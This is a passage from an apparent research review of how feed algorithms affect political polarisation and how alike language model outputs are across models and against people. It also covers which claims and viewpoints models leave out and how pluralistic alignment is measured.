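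The accounts people follow explain some of Meta's other null results less convincingly. One experiment showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, which reduces the influence of accounts they already follow, but found no effect on polarisation. Opinions formed over years of use may persist for other reasons, or the change in exposure may not have mattered much. Facebook and Instagram in 2020 also had different owners, users and algorithms from X in 2023, so the X experiment doesn't prove that Meta's algorithms had political effects. It does show that the chronological-feed experiment couldn't rule them out.

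### A shift in opinion is not polarisation

The shift on X doesn't by itself show that the algorithm polarised people. As with the shifted ratings of the driving charge, everyone could have moved by the same 0.12 standard deviations without becoming more divided.

The average shift of 0.12 seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. About 46% of participants were Democrats. If their views didn't change at all, everyone else's would have shifted by about 0.22 on average, and the gap between the two groups' views on policy would have widened by that amount.

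The algorithm may still have divided people over policy, because the null result for affective polarisation concerns only their feelings about the parties. Testing this would require measuring the spread or clustering of their policy opinions.

### Reranking hostile posts

Two experiments have slightly reduced affective polarisation by changing which kinds of posts appear in a feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's For You feeds on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025.

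A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of them. About 11% of the posts in participants' feeds were hostile before the reranking began. The study had 1,256 participants and ran for three days of ordinary use followed by seven of reranking.

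People's warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree feeling thermometer when the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and fell by 2.5 degrees when it added more such posts. Both effects are statistically significant, but their confidence intervals nearly reach zero. The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while the second raised it by only 23%, which makes it hard to say how much a given change in exposure would affect warmth.

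Piccardi and colleagues asked people to rate only the other party, so they measured one of the two ratings that make up affective polarisation. They also did not compare X's algorithm with a chronological feed. Their results show that the amount of hostile content in a feed affects how people rate the other party, but not that X's ranking shows users more of this content than they would otherwise see.

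These participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, and their feelings still changed within a week, so long exposure to an algorithm doesn't stop later changes in their feeds from affecting people. The type of content removed may matter more than whether a feed is ranked or chronological.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last. In an experiment from September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The alternatives used language models to find posts that challenge political stereotypes, news from a range of credible outlets, or "bridging" posts, which appeal to people on both sides or express qualities such as curiosity and compassion.

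Averaged over the five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Ana's gap of 50 would become 48.5. The gap shrank partly because people became warmer towards the other party and partly because they became cooler towards their own.

Only two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect on their own. One promoted bridging posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added news. Promoting bridging posts without demoting hostile ones had no significant effect, although Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish this version from the one that did both. They detected no change in support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news.

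The alternative rankings also made people's reported experiences of the platforms slightly worse. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell a little, but time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, so a less polarising feed does not always reduce engagement.

Both experiments ran only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media on their phones. They also changed the feeds of only a small group. If a platform made such a change for all users, politicians and journalists might write different posts, which could make the effect larger. The evidence so far supports a small effect on how people feel about the other party, similar in size over a week and over several months.

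### Language models as rerankers

Those experiments used language models to identify particular kinds of posts. A platform could also give a model a person's history and have it choose what fits best. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested this on 9,848 short viewing sessions from 97 Americans. For each session, a model received summaries of ten videos the person had watched and of YouTube's 30 sidebar suggestions, then ranked the suggestions.

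The researchers focused on right-leaning sessions, which were more common in their data. They measured the probability that a video sharing the session's political leaning would rank above one that didn't. A score of 0.5 means that the order ignores political leaning. The table gives this score, and the same kind of score for matching topics and for conspiratorial or extreme videos, with the range across three models:

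| Order of suggestions | Same political leaning | Same topic | Conspiratorial or extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Language model asked only to personalise | 0.59–0.71 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The language models suggested videos on more relevant topics but also favoured the viewer's political side, although the prompt didn't ask for that. Their top ten suggestions covered a narrower range of political leanings than YouTube's did. A simple ranking by embedding similarity had much the same effect, so the narrowing comes from matching videos to the viewer's history, not from anything peculiar to language models.

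In ordinary sessions, videos on the same topic often share the same political leaning, so Ghasemian and colleagues also built artificial sessions that separated the two. In one test, the models ranked videos on the same topic from the opposite side against videos on a different topic from the same side. They mostly favoured the same topic for abortion and immigration, but tended to favour the same side for elections. When all the videos were on one topic, every method promoted those that matched the leaning of the viewing history. A reranker can therefore show people opposing views when the only alternative is a different topic, and still favour their own side when videos from both sides cover the same topic.

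The researchers then added instructions to broaden the range of topics and political views and to demote conspiratorial or extreme material. The score for such material fell to between 0.24 and 0.43, below YouTube's. The range of political leanings widened again, but only to about YouTube's level. The models lost most of their advantage in relevance, though their rankings were still as relevant as YouTube's or slightly more so. Whether the same model narrows a person's suggestions can therefore depend on a few sentences in its prompt.

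YouTube's score of 0.50 covers only the order of the 30 suggestions, which YouTube had already selected from its whole catalogue, so it doesn't show that the recommender ignores politics. The political labels came from one of the three models tested, GPT-4o-mini, which may have made the same mistakes when it labelled the videos and when it ranked them. The other two models and the embedding method showed the same narrowing, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the result. No viewers took part in the test, so it measures what people would be offered, and the effect on what they would watch or think is unknown.

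## How alike language model outputs are

Someone who asks a language model a question usually reads one answer, whereas YouTube's sidebar shows dozens of suggestions at once. People therefore see how much the answers vary only when they ask again or try another model. Intra-model repetition is the similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt, and inter-model similarity is the similarity between different models' answers to it.

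### Repetition within models and similarity between them

Suppose two models each write many metaphors for time. The table gives the chance that two of their answers use the same metaphor:

| Model A's metaphors | Model B's metaphors | Two answers from one model | One answer from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a river | Always a river | 100% | 100% |
| Always a river | Always a thief | 100% | 0% |
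| River, thief, candle and train equally | The same four equally | 25% | 25% |

Two models can each be as repetitive as possible and still differ from each other. If one always writes about a river and the other always writes about a thief, a person who tries both gets two ideas. But if both models use the same four metaphors equally often, trying the second adds no more variety than asking the first again.

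Embeddings allow a similar comparison for longer texts. Let $D_{\text{intra}}$ be the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between two answers from the same model, averaged over both models, and $D_{\text{inter}}$ the average distance between one answer from each. If every answer's vector has length 1, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the averages of each model's vectors, then

$$D_{\text{inter}} = D_{\text{intra}} + \tfrac12\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

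The distance between two models' answers, $D_{\text{inter}}$, combines the spread of each model's own answers with the gap between the models' average answers. It can shrink because the averages move closer or because each model's own answers become more alike. A study that reports only $D_{\text{inter}}$ can't show which happened.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, produced the best-known evidence that models give similar answers. They used logs of real chatbot conversations to build Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 queries that each have many good answers. More than half ask for creative content, such as a motto or a product description. The researchers put 100 of these queries to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per query from each model, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

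They then embedded the answers and averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers from the same model. For the 25 models they describe in detail, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers were identical. For example, when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

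Jiang and colleagues describe their sampling settings as highly random, but the models would have produced somewhat more variety without the top-p cut-off.

The researchers also pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers to each query and counted how many models had written the 50 most similar ones. The average was about eight, which they interpret as a sign of convergence. The count could be as low as one if each model wrote in its own distinct way. But Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, and nobody knows what it would be for 25 people.

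### Answers to the same prompt

Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes 0.8 look very high. But those pairs mostly answer different queries. For example, one answer might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same query would score higher than these random pairs.

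Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a better null baseline in answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them from 43 of the original models. They wanted pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. For 15 prompts, they used a language model to label the main idea of each answer. For 50 prompts, they used an algorithm to group answers by their embeddings, then compared answers from different groups.

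| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, same or different ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | Not reported | 61% |

Most of the rise from 0.11 therefore comes from the answers sharing a prompt, and a score above 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. The original study's pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so a smaller effect remains.

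That remaining effect is hard to interpret. The 61% includes pairs that repeat an idea, which naturally score higher than pairs chosen for having different ideas. The effect therefore shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they repeat them more than people would. The comparison is also rough because the 61% refers to pairs from a single model, while the pairs with different ideas come from a pool of many models' answers. The baseline may also be too high if models share a writing style that makes even different ideas sound alike.

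### Metaphors for time

Jiang and colleagues illustrate their finding with 25 models' metaphors for time, which they describe as forming two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models, each of which wrote 50 answers. A language model recorded everything that each answer compared time to:

| Time is compared to | Share of 750 answers |
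|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% |
| A pickpocket | 16.4% |
| A weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |
| Currency | 4.1% |
| A train | 4.1% |

The full list has 37 metaphors, 23 of which appeared in fewer than seven answers each. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers, mostly from five of the models, gave several metaphors. Most of the rare metaphors appeared only in those answers. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% chose the river. If three people each received one of these 617 answers at random, there would be a 62% chance that all three got the river.

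The effective number of metaphors is 6.2 with the menus and 1.9 without them. The data without the menus show one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, though two equally common clusters would give a similar number. Of the answers from the 43 original models, 90% included a river and only 3% included anything to do with weaving. The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, and it understates how concentrated the answers are.

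Time is also an extreme example. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, including love, travel and the internet, and individual models repeated themselves most when the topic was time.

### Comparing models with people

People might choose the river too. The comparison goes back at least to the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and a model that imitated human writing perfectly would use it often. To show that models' answers are less varied than the human writing they may replace, researchers need people's answers to the same prompts.

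Human-written answers are hard to collect because people who take part in online studies can paste in a chatbot's answer. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, but these were ratings of models' answers.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took human answers from OpenAssistant2, an existing collection to which 13,500 volunteers contributed. The team selected 390 prompts in 13 languages, typically with about three human answers each, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models. They used the same embedding model and sampling settings as Jiang and colleagues.

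| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.657 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| The same model | 0.857 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because the researchers couldn't ask one person the same question 50 times. The gap in similarity is 0.093, and models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. Davey and colleagues also defend comparing one model with several people, which gives a larger gap, arguing that most people hear from many others but consult the same model. That comparison is a reasonable way to estimate what someone loses by relying on one chatbot, but it doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than a person would.

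The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which might affect how similar they measured. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model and several people. The researchers did not repeat the comparison between different models and different people with shortened answers or another embedding model, so that result is less certain.

Similarity can also be low because answers are incoherent. The smallest models sometimes wrote nonsense in Japanese or Basque, which the embedding-based measure counted as variety. The models' answers tended to be more alike in languages the models translated better. This pattern held when the researchers left out cases where a model often answered in the wrong language.

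### Twenty-five measures instead of one

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of answers with an embedding similarity of 0.85 that people rated only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. The answers covered different content and differed greatly in length and layout. To find out how common such mismatches are, the researchers had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair.

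Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning. Its correlation with their ratings of similarity in form (how the answers were written) was only 0.14 and not statistically significant. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model gave a higher correlation with meaning, 0.61, although 90 pairs are too few to measure the difference precisely.

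The researchers then compared 18 models on 279 Infinity-Chat prompts, using 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, layout and style. These have different units, so the researchers converted each one to a normalised score:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average distance between two answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. *N* is 1 if different models' answers are as close as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

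| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Models therefore tend to express similar content in different words, and each has its own way of starting an answer. Of the 25 measures, the embedding makes models look most alike.

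The random pairs mostly answer different prompts, so *N* shares the weakness of the original Hivemind comparison. This matters in the data from Davey and colleagues, where the average distance is 0.143 within a model and 0.250 between models. If unrelated answers are at a distance of 0.89, as in the reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, *N* is 0.86. If the reference is instead two people answering the same prompt, at a distance of 0.343, *N* falls to 0.47. The distance between models is then about halfway between the distance within one model and the distance between people. Qiu and colleagues use *N* to rank measures rather than as an absolute scale.

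### Are models becoming more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They sorted the models into nine release periods and compared models from different companies within each period. On the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average embedding distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Infinity-Chat prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

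The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time. However, they collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they measured $D_{\text{inter}}$ but not $D_{\text{intra}}$. Part of the fall could be due to each model becoming more repetitive.

Qiu and colleagues measured the distances between outputs within and between 15 open-weight models, taking one release a year from each of five model families from 2024 to 2026. Distances within models changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them. They conclude that outputs from the same model have become more alike, but outputs from different models have not.

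Both studies found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10% in Qiu and colleagues' study. Qiu and colleagues also matched answers sentence by sentence, and by that measure the distance rose by 9.6%. This suggests that newer models' answers are more alike in gist but less alike in detail. Differences in answer length also grew by 32%, which may explain some of the drop in matching sentences.

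Counting measures gives the way models end their answers as much weight as the content. The endings had the largest increase in distance between models, at 169%. But models can differ in whether they end with an offer of further help and still give the same advice. The evidence that individual models have become more repetitive is therefore stronger than the evidence that their ideas have moved apart.

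### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) counts answers as similar only if they are exactly the same word, so it needs no embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool, a cheese or something from another category, repeating each of 96 prompts eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When the models could pick any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity".

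The one-word limit doesn't explain this, because oak was equally dominant when models could reply at length. Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain it either. If models had picked among the same answers in proportion to how common the words are, the favourite answer would have made up 12% of answers on average, rather than the observed 63%.

Parikh scores each answer by how surprising it is given the other models' answers:

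$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n(a)+1}{M+V}$$

Here *n*(*a*) is the number of times other models gave answer *a*, *M* is the total number of their answers, and *V* is the number of distinct answers in the category. Each extra bit means an answer is half as common among other models. Average scores ranged from 1.0 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.3 for Phi-4.

The census also shows that a model can answer consistently and still differ from other models. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts, while most other models usually gave different answers. WizardLM-2, by contrast, scored 3.0 bits under ordinary sampling but 0.9 at temperature 0, so most of its unusual answers came from random sampling.

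Even when language models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. When asked to name a condiment, they mostly answered ketchup, and 91% of the other answers were mustard.

For a human baseline, Parikh used answers that American undergraduates gave in about 2004, long before they could have copied them from a chatbot. The students listed as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh used each student's first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of students named oak first. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of students but appeared in three of 828 model answers.

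Pooling eight answers per model could distort the comparison, so Parikh also gave each model one vote in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. This is the clearest evidence so far that models are more alike than people, although the students were a narrow group and listing several items differs from choosing one. The models gave more varied answers than the students when asked for a country. Two thirds of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

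The census doesn't support a general trend towards conformity either. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more typical answers than older ones, but several fifth-generation Claude models gave less typical ones. The overall trend was no longer statistically significant once Parikh separated small models from large ones.

### Where the similarity comes from

Models could resemble one another because they learned from similar text or because companies then train them to be similar assistants. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the similarity begins in the base model and that post-training mostly reveals and amplifies it.

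The researchers fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general question-and-answer examples and 30 metaphors in the format "X is a Y". None of the examples used the topics or images they later tested. The model still clearly favoured certain metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, which suggests that it had these preferences before fine-tuning.

The researchers next added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When this was the metaphor the model already used most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's later answers. The model didn't adopt implausible metaphors from food, such as time as a sandwich. However, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor for time were enough to make the model use it, so Fortier and colleagues go too far when they conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it.

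They also tested base models, which have had no fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 completed a plain sentence beginning "time is" with varied images, including rubber bands and worms. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." at the start of the prompt, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. With the same opening, OLMo 3 compared time to a thief 85% of the time, and Qwen3 76%. A base model can therefore be very repetitive when it imitates an assistant, but different base models don't always repeat the same idea. The models agreed more on other topics, and all three most often described doubt as a shadow and language as a bridge.

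Parikh reached a similar conclusion with checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B. When ranking a short list of the 105 models' most popular answers in each category, the base model already put the overall favourite first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Fine-tuning on example answers did not change that percentage, but it brought the model's own answers much closer to those of other models. Its average surprise score fell from 5.9 bits to 2.4, partly because the model learned to answer the question at all. Later training stages reduced the score only to 2.2.

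"Serendipity" is an exception. The base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning on example answers, the model chose it 14% of the time. Fine-tuning seems to have created this preference, and the later stages reduced the word's share to 2%.

Later training stages can matter more for longer answers. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3, another model whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.25 after fine-tuning on example answers to 0.17 after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

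Jiang and colleagues suggest how such training might narrow a model's answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared the ratings with scores from reward models, which developers use to grade answers during training. The scores matched people's average ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher than the rest, training with it could make a language model give that answer more often, though Jiang and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

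Developers can also make a model's answers more varied after training the base model. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 come from the same base model, but their average scores in the census were 1.6 and 3.2 bits. The difference was much smaller at temperature 0, so the newer model's training mainly widened the range of answers it gives when sampling.

### What prompting changes

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method that discards tokens much less likely than the most likely one and so allows a higher temperature. Even then, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers would have to change how they train models to make the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other methods, particularly as earlier human evaluations hadn't shown that min-p increases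 variety.

The researchers tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic, across 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. With these two prompts, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, counting only answers that a language model could assign to a single idea. The embeddings also spread out in more directions, with the effective number rising from 44 to 120 for the poet prompt.

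The effective number of ideas rose much less, from 3.3 to 4.0, and chance could explain the increase. The share of answers that the labelling model could not assign to one idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so the new prompts may have produced ideas that the count missed. Prompting makes answers less similar as texts and the most common idea less common, but the results don't show that it gives people more ideas to choose from. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were any better.

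In the census, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12 when Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit" instead of just a fruit. But 44% of the answers were durian, and the top three fruits accounted for 84%. People who ask for originality with the same prompt may get a less common answer than "apple", but many of them will get the same one.

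## Which claims and viewpoints language models leave out

The number of words two answers share does not reliably show whether they express the same viewpoint. Suppose one model writes, "The city should charge drivers, because the money would pay for better buses," and another writes, "The city should not charge drivers, because the money would not pay for better buses." These answers share nearly all their words but take opposite stances. A third model might write, "Make motorists pay at the city limits and spend the takings on public transport," which makes the same argument as the first answer but shares hardly any words with it.

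Embeddings are better at recognising rewording than at detecting contradiction. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) report a cosine similarity of 0.94 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added. Changing "information theory" to "quantum theory" produces a different, false claim, but the similarity is still 0.805. Researchers therefore have to compare the claims in models' answers to find out what the models leave out.

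### Counting distinct claims

Wright and colleagues tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics. Some topics are general, such as democracy and plastic waste, while others are people and events from 12 countries, such as Nelson Mandela and the French Revolution. For each model and topic, the method had four steps:

1. The researchers asked about the topic in 200 different ways, for example by requesting an essay on it.
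2. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, split the answers into separate claims.
3. A smaller model, trained to detect when one sentence implies another, compared similar claims. Two claims went into the same group if each implied the other.
4. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims (order 1) from the groups' shares.

"The charge would cut traffic by a fifth" implies "The charge would cut traffic", but the second does not imply the first, so they count as two claims. A claim and its negation also count as two, however similar their embeddings are. The models' 1.7 million answers contained 70 million claims.

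Sample size matters here too. A model that makes few different claims soon repeats them, while a more varied model keeps producing new ones, so samples of equal size understate the difference between the two. The researchers therefore estimated each sample's coverage, which is the probability that the next claim would belong to a group they had already seen:

$$C = 1-\frac{(n-1)\,s^2}{n\,\big((n-1)\,s+2d\big)}$$

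Here *n* is the number of claims, *s* is the number of groups with one claim and *d* is the number of groups with two. If 1,000 claims include 200 groups of one and 100 groups of two, coverage is about 80%. Before comparing models on a topic, the researchers cut each sample down at random until its coverage matched the lowest.

They also applied the method to the top 40 Google results for each topic:

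| Source of the claims | Effective number of claims |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory (average) | 940 |
| Models supplied with web pages (average) | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| Google results | 3,110 |

In every model family except Qwen, newer releases generally made more varied claims. GPT-5's effective number was more than five times GPT-4o's. The search results' effective number was still 19% higher than GPT-5's, and the true gap is probably larger, because the search samples had much lower coverage than the models'.

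The rise over time and Qiu and colleagues' evidence that individual models have become more repetitive may both hold, because Qiu and colleagues repeated the same prompt while Wright and colleagues varied it. A model can produce nearly the same essay on democracy every time and still include different facts when asked for a speech. Newer models may also write longer answers, which leave more room for uncommon details after the basic facts. When Wright and colleagues measured whole-text similarity instead, most of the improvement over time disappeared.

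Small models had an effective number about 405 higher than large ones, which Wright and colleagues attribute to large models memorising more of their training text. But small models also tend to make more mistakes, and because the method doesn't check whether claims are true, it counts every new mistake as a new claim. Some of the small models' extra diversity may therefore come from errors.

Comparing the models' claims with Wikipedia gives better evidence of what the models leave out. For eight countries, the researchers matched the models' claims about local topics to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the answers reflected a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles than from the local ones, and the reverse was true for none. All the prompts were in English, so the comparison doesn't show what answers people would get if they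 asked in Korean or Portuguese.

Supplying the models with web pages helped most on topics from countries where the search results were most varied. The United States was among the countries that benefited most, perhaps partly because the researchers had searched from the US region.

### Which topics gain and lose prominence

An effective number doesn't identify the missing claims. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tried to identify those missing from model output about solutions to climate change. They studied generative monoculture, in which model output is much less varied than the training data available for the same task. Because training data are hard to compare directly, they used base models as the reference and measured what changed after post-training.

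The researchers compared each base model in eight families of open models with a post-trained version of similar size and a larger post-trained one. Each model gave 50 one-sentence answers to each of 64 versions of a question, such as how best to resolve the climate crisis. GPT-5 mini extracted key terms from the answers. The researchers grouped a sample of 12,000 terms into 48 topics by hand, with help from a clustering algorithm. Software then assigned each remaining term to the topic of the most similar terms, and was right about 88% of the time.

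For each topic, they then fitted a model of the probability *p* that an answer mentions it:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{post}}\,x_{\text{post}} + \beta_{\text{large}}\,x_{\text{large}} + \gamma_{\text{family}} + \delta_{\text{prompt}}$$

The first *x* term is 1 for a post-trained model of similar size and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for a large post-trained model and 0 otherwise. The last two terms adjust for differences between model families and between wordings in how often a topic comes up. Each β is therefore the change in log-odds from the base model after this adjustment.

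The researchers repeated the exercise for poverty and homelessness, with 64 topics and only the large post-trained models. The main shifts were:

| Problem | More prominent after post-training | Less prominent after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Renewable energy, energy efficiency | Collective action and political change, alternative economic systems, nuclear energy |
| Poverty and homelessness | Universal basic income, retraining | Reform of landlordship, pension reform |

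In the large models, the log-odds of renewable energy appearing rose by 3.8, which multiplies the odds by about 45. Peter and colleagues write that it became almost 50 times more likely to appear, but its probability rose by a smaller factor than its odds. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, for example, the large model would mention it in 83%, or about eight times as often.

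They interpret the climate results as a bias towards technical fixes. The poverty results complicate this reading, because universal basic income is hardly a technical fix. They also list "basic income" under alternative economic systems in the climate study. Post-training may favour the best-known solutions to a given problem, whether technical or not.

The wording of the question also matters. A model asked to name the best solution in one sentence must leave out nearly everything, so it might still include a missing topic in a full essay. Base models also received a slightly different prompt because they complete text instead of following instructions.

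Researchers need to name the topics and models they studied because the results differ between them. Nuclear energy, for example, lost prominence in the open models after post-training, but appeared much more often in the answers of four commercial or newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. These models also promoted carbon pricing more. Asking them to brainstorm 15 varied ideas first made renewable energy less dominant, but barely restored the political and economic topics. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically for climate questions, stayed closest to the base models' mix. Peter and colleagues take this as support for using many specialised models, though a single model is weak evidence for that.

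### All views in one answer, or each view in its share

Topics and claims are not stances. A model could list a hundred different facts about the driving charge, all of them in its favour. To judge whether a model represents the stances people hold, a researcher must first decide what good representation would look like. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two standards that people often confuse:

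- **Overton pluralism:** an answer presents the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions acceptable in public debate.
- **Distributional pluralism:** across many answers, each view appears as often as it does in a given population.

Suppose 50% of a town supports the charge because it cleans the air, 30% opposes it because it hurts low-paid commuters, and 20% because it hurts shops. Model A always explains all three views, then sides with the first. Model B gives only one view per answer, choosing each in proportion to its public support.

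| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views covered by one answer | 100% | 33% |
| Distance between the views it backs and public opinion | 0.5 | 0 |

The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

Model A passes only the first test, and Model B passes only the second. Model A therefore better informs someone who reads a single answer, but someone using a model to simulate a survey needs Model B.

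*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that post-training moves models from distributional pluralism towards Overton pluralism. Post-trained models write longer answers that combine points a base model would spread over several answers, and they drop irrelevant and unhelpful material. On this account, much of the apparent loss of variety between answers isn't a loss of information. The climate study can't test this argument because its one-sentence answers left little room to combine points.

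A model can score well on one of these standards and still leave out a viewpoint. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a group whose members choose three answers in the shares 70%, 20% and 10%. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% is only 0.1 away from the group's real distribution, but it leaves out the answer chosen by one person in ten. They also describe two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of something and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions perfectly matches the whole population, yet its distance from each group is 0.6.

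### How many views an answer covers

The main benchmark for Overton pluralism is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 Americans to match the country's population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote a short opinion on three of 60 contested questions, voted on at least ten other people's opinions and rated how well eight models' answers represented their own view.

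An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. If a group's average rating for an answer was at least 4 out of 5, the answer covered that viewpoint. The score is the average share of viewpoints covered:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{viewpoints covered}}{\text{all viewpoints found}}$$

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only support for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it, and would give the same answer 0.66.

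The eight models, which were leading ones in early 2025, did poorly. Scores adjusted for question difficulty ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17, and combining the best of all eight models' answers would score 0.69. In the weighted version, only DeepSeek V3 did better than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

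These figures probably exaggerate how much the answers left out. A group whose average rating is 3.9 counts as completely uncovered, and people may give a low rating to an answer that includes their view but treats it briefly or coolly. Each question also had only about 60 participants, who formed about eight groups on average, so the result for a rare viewpoint may depend on the ratings of two or three people. The unweighted score still counts that viewpoint as much as the majority's.

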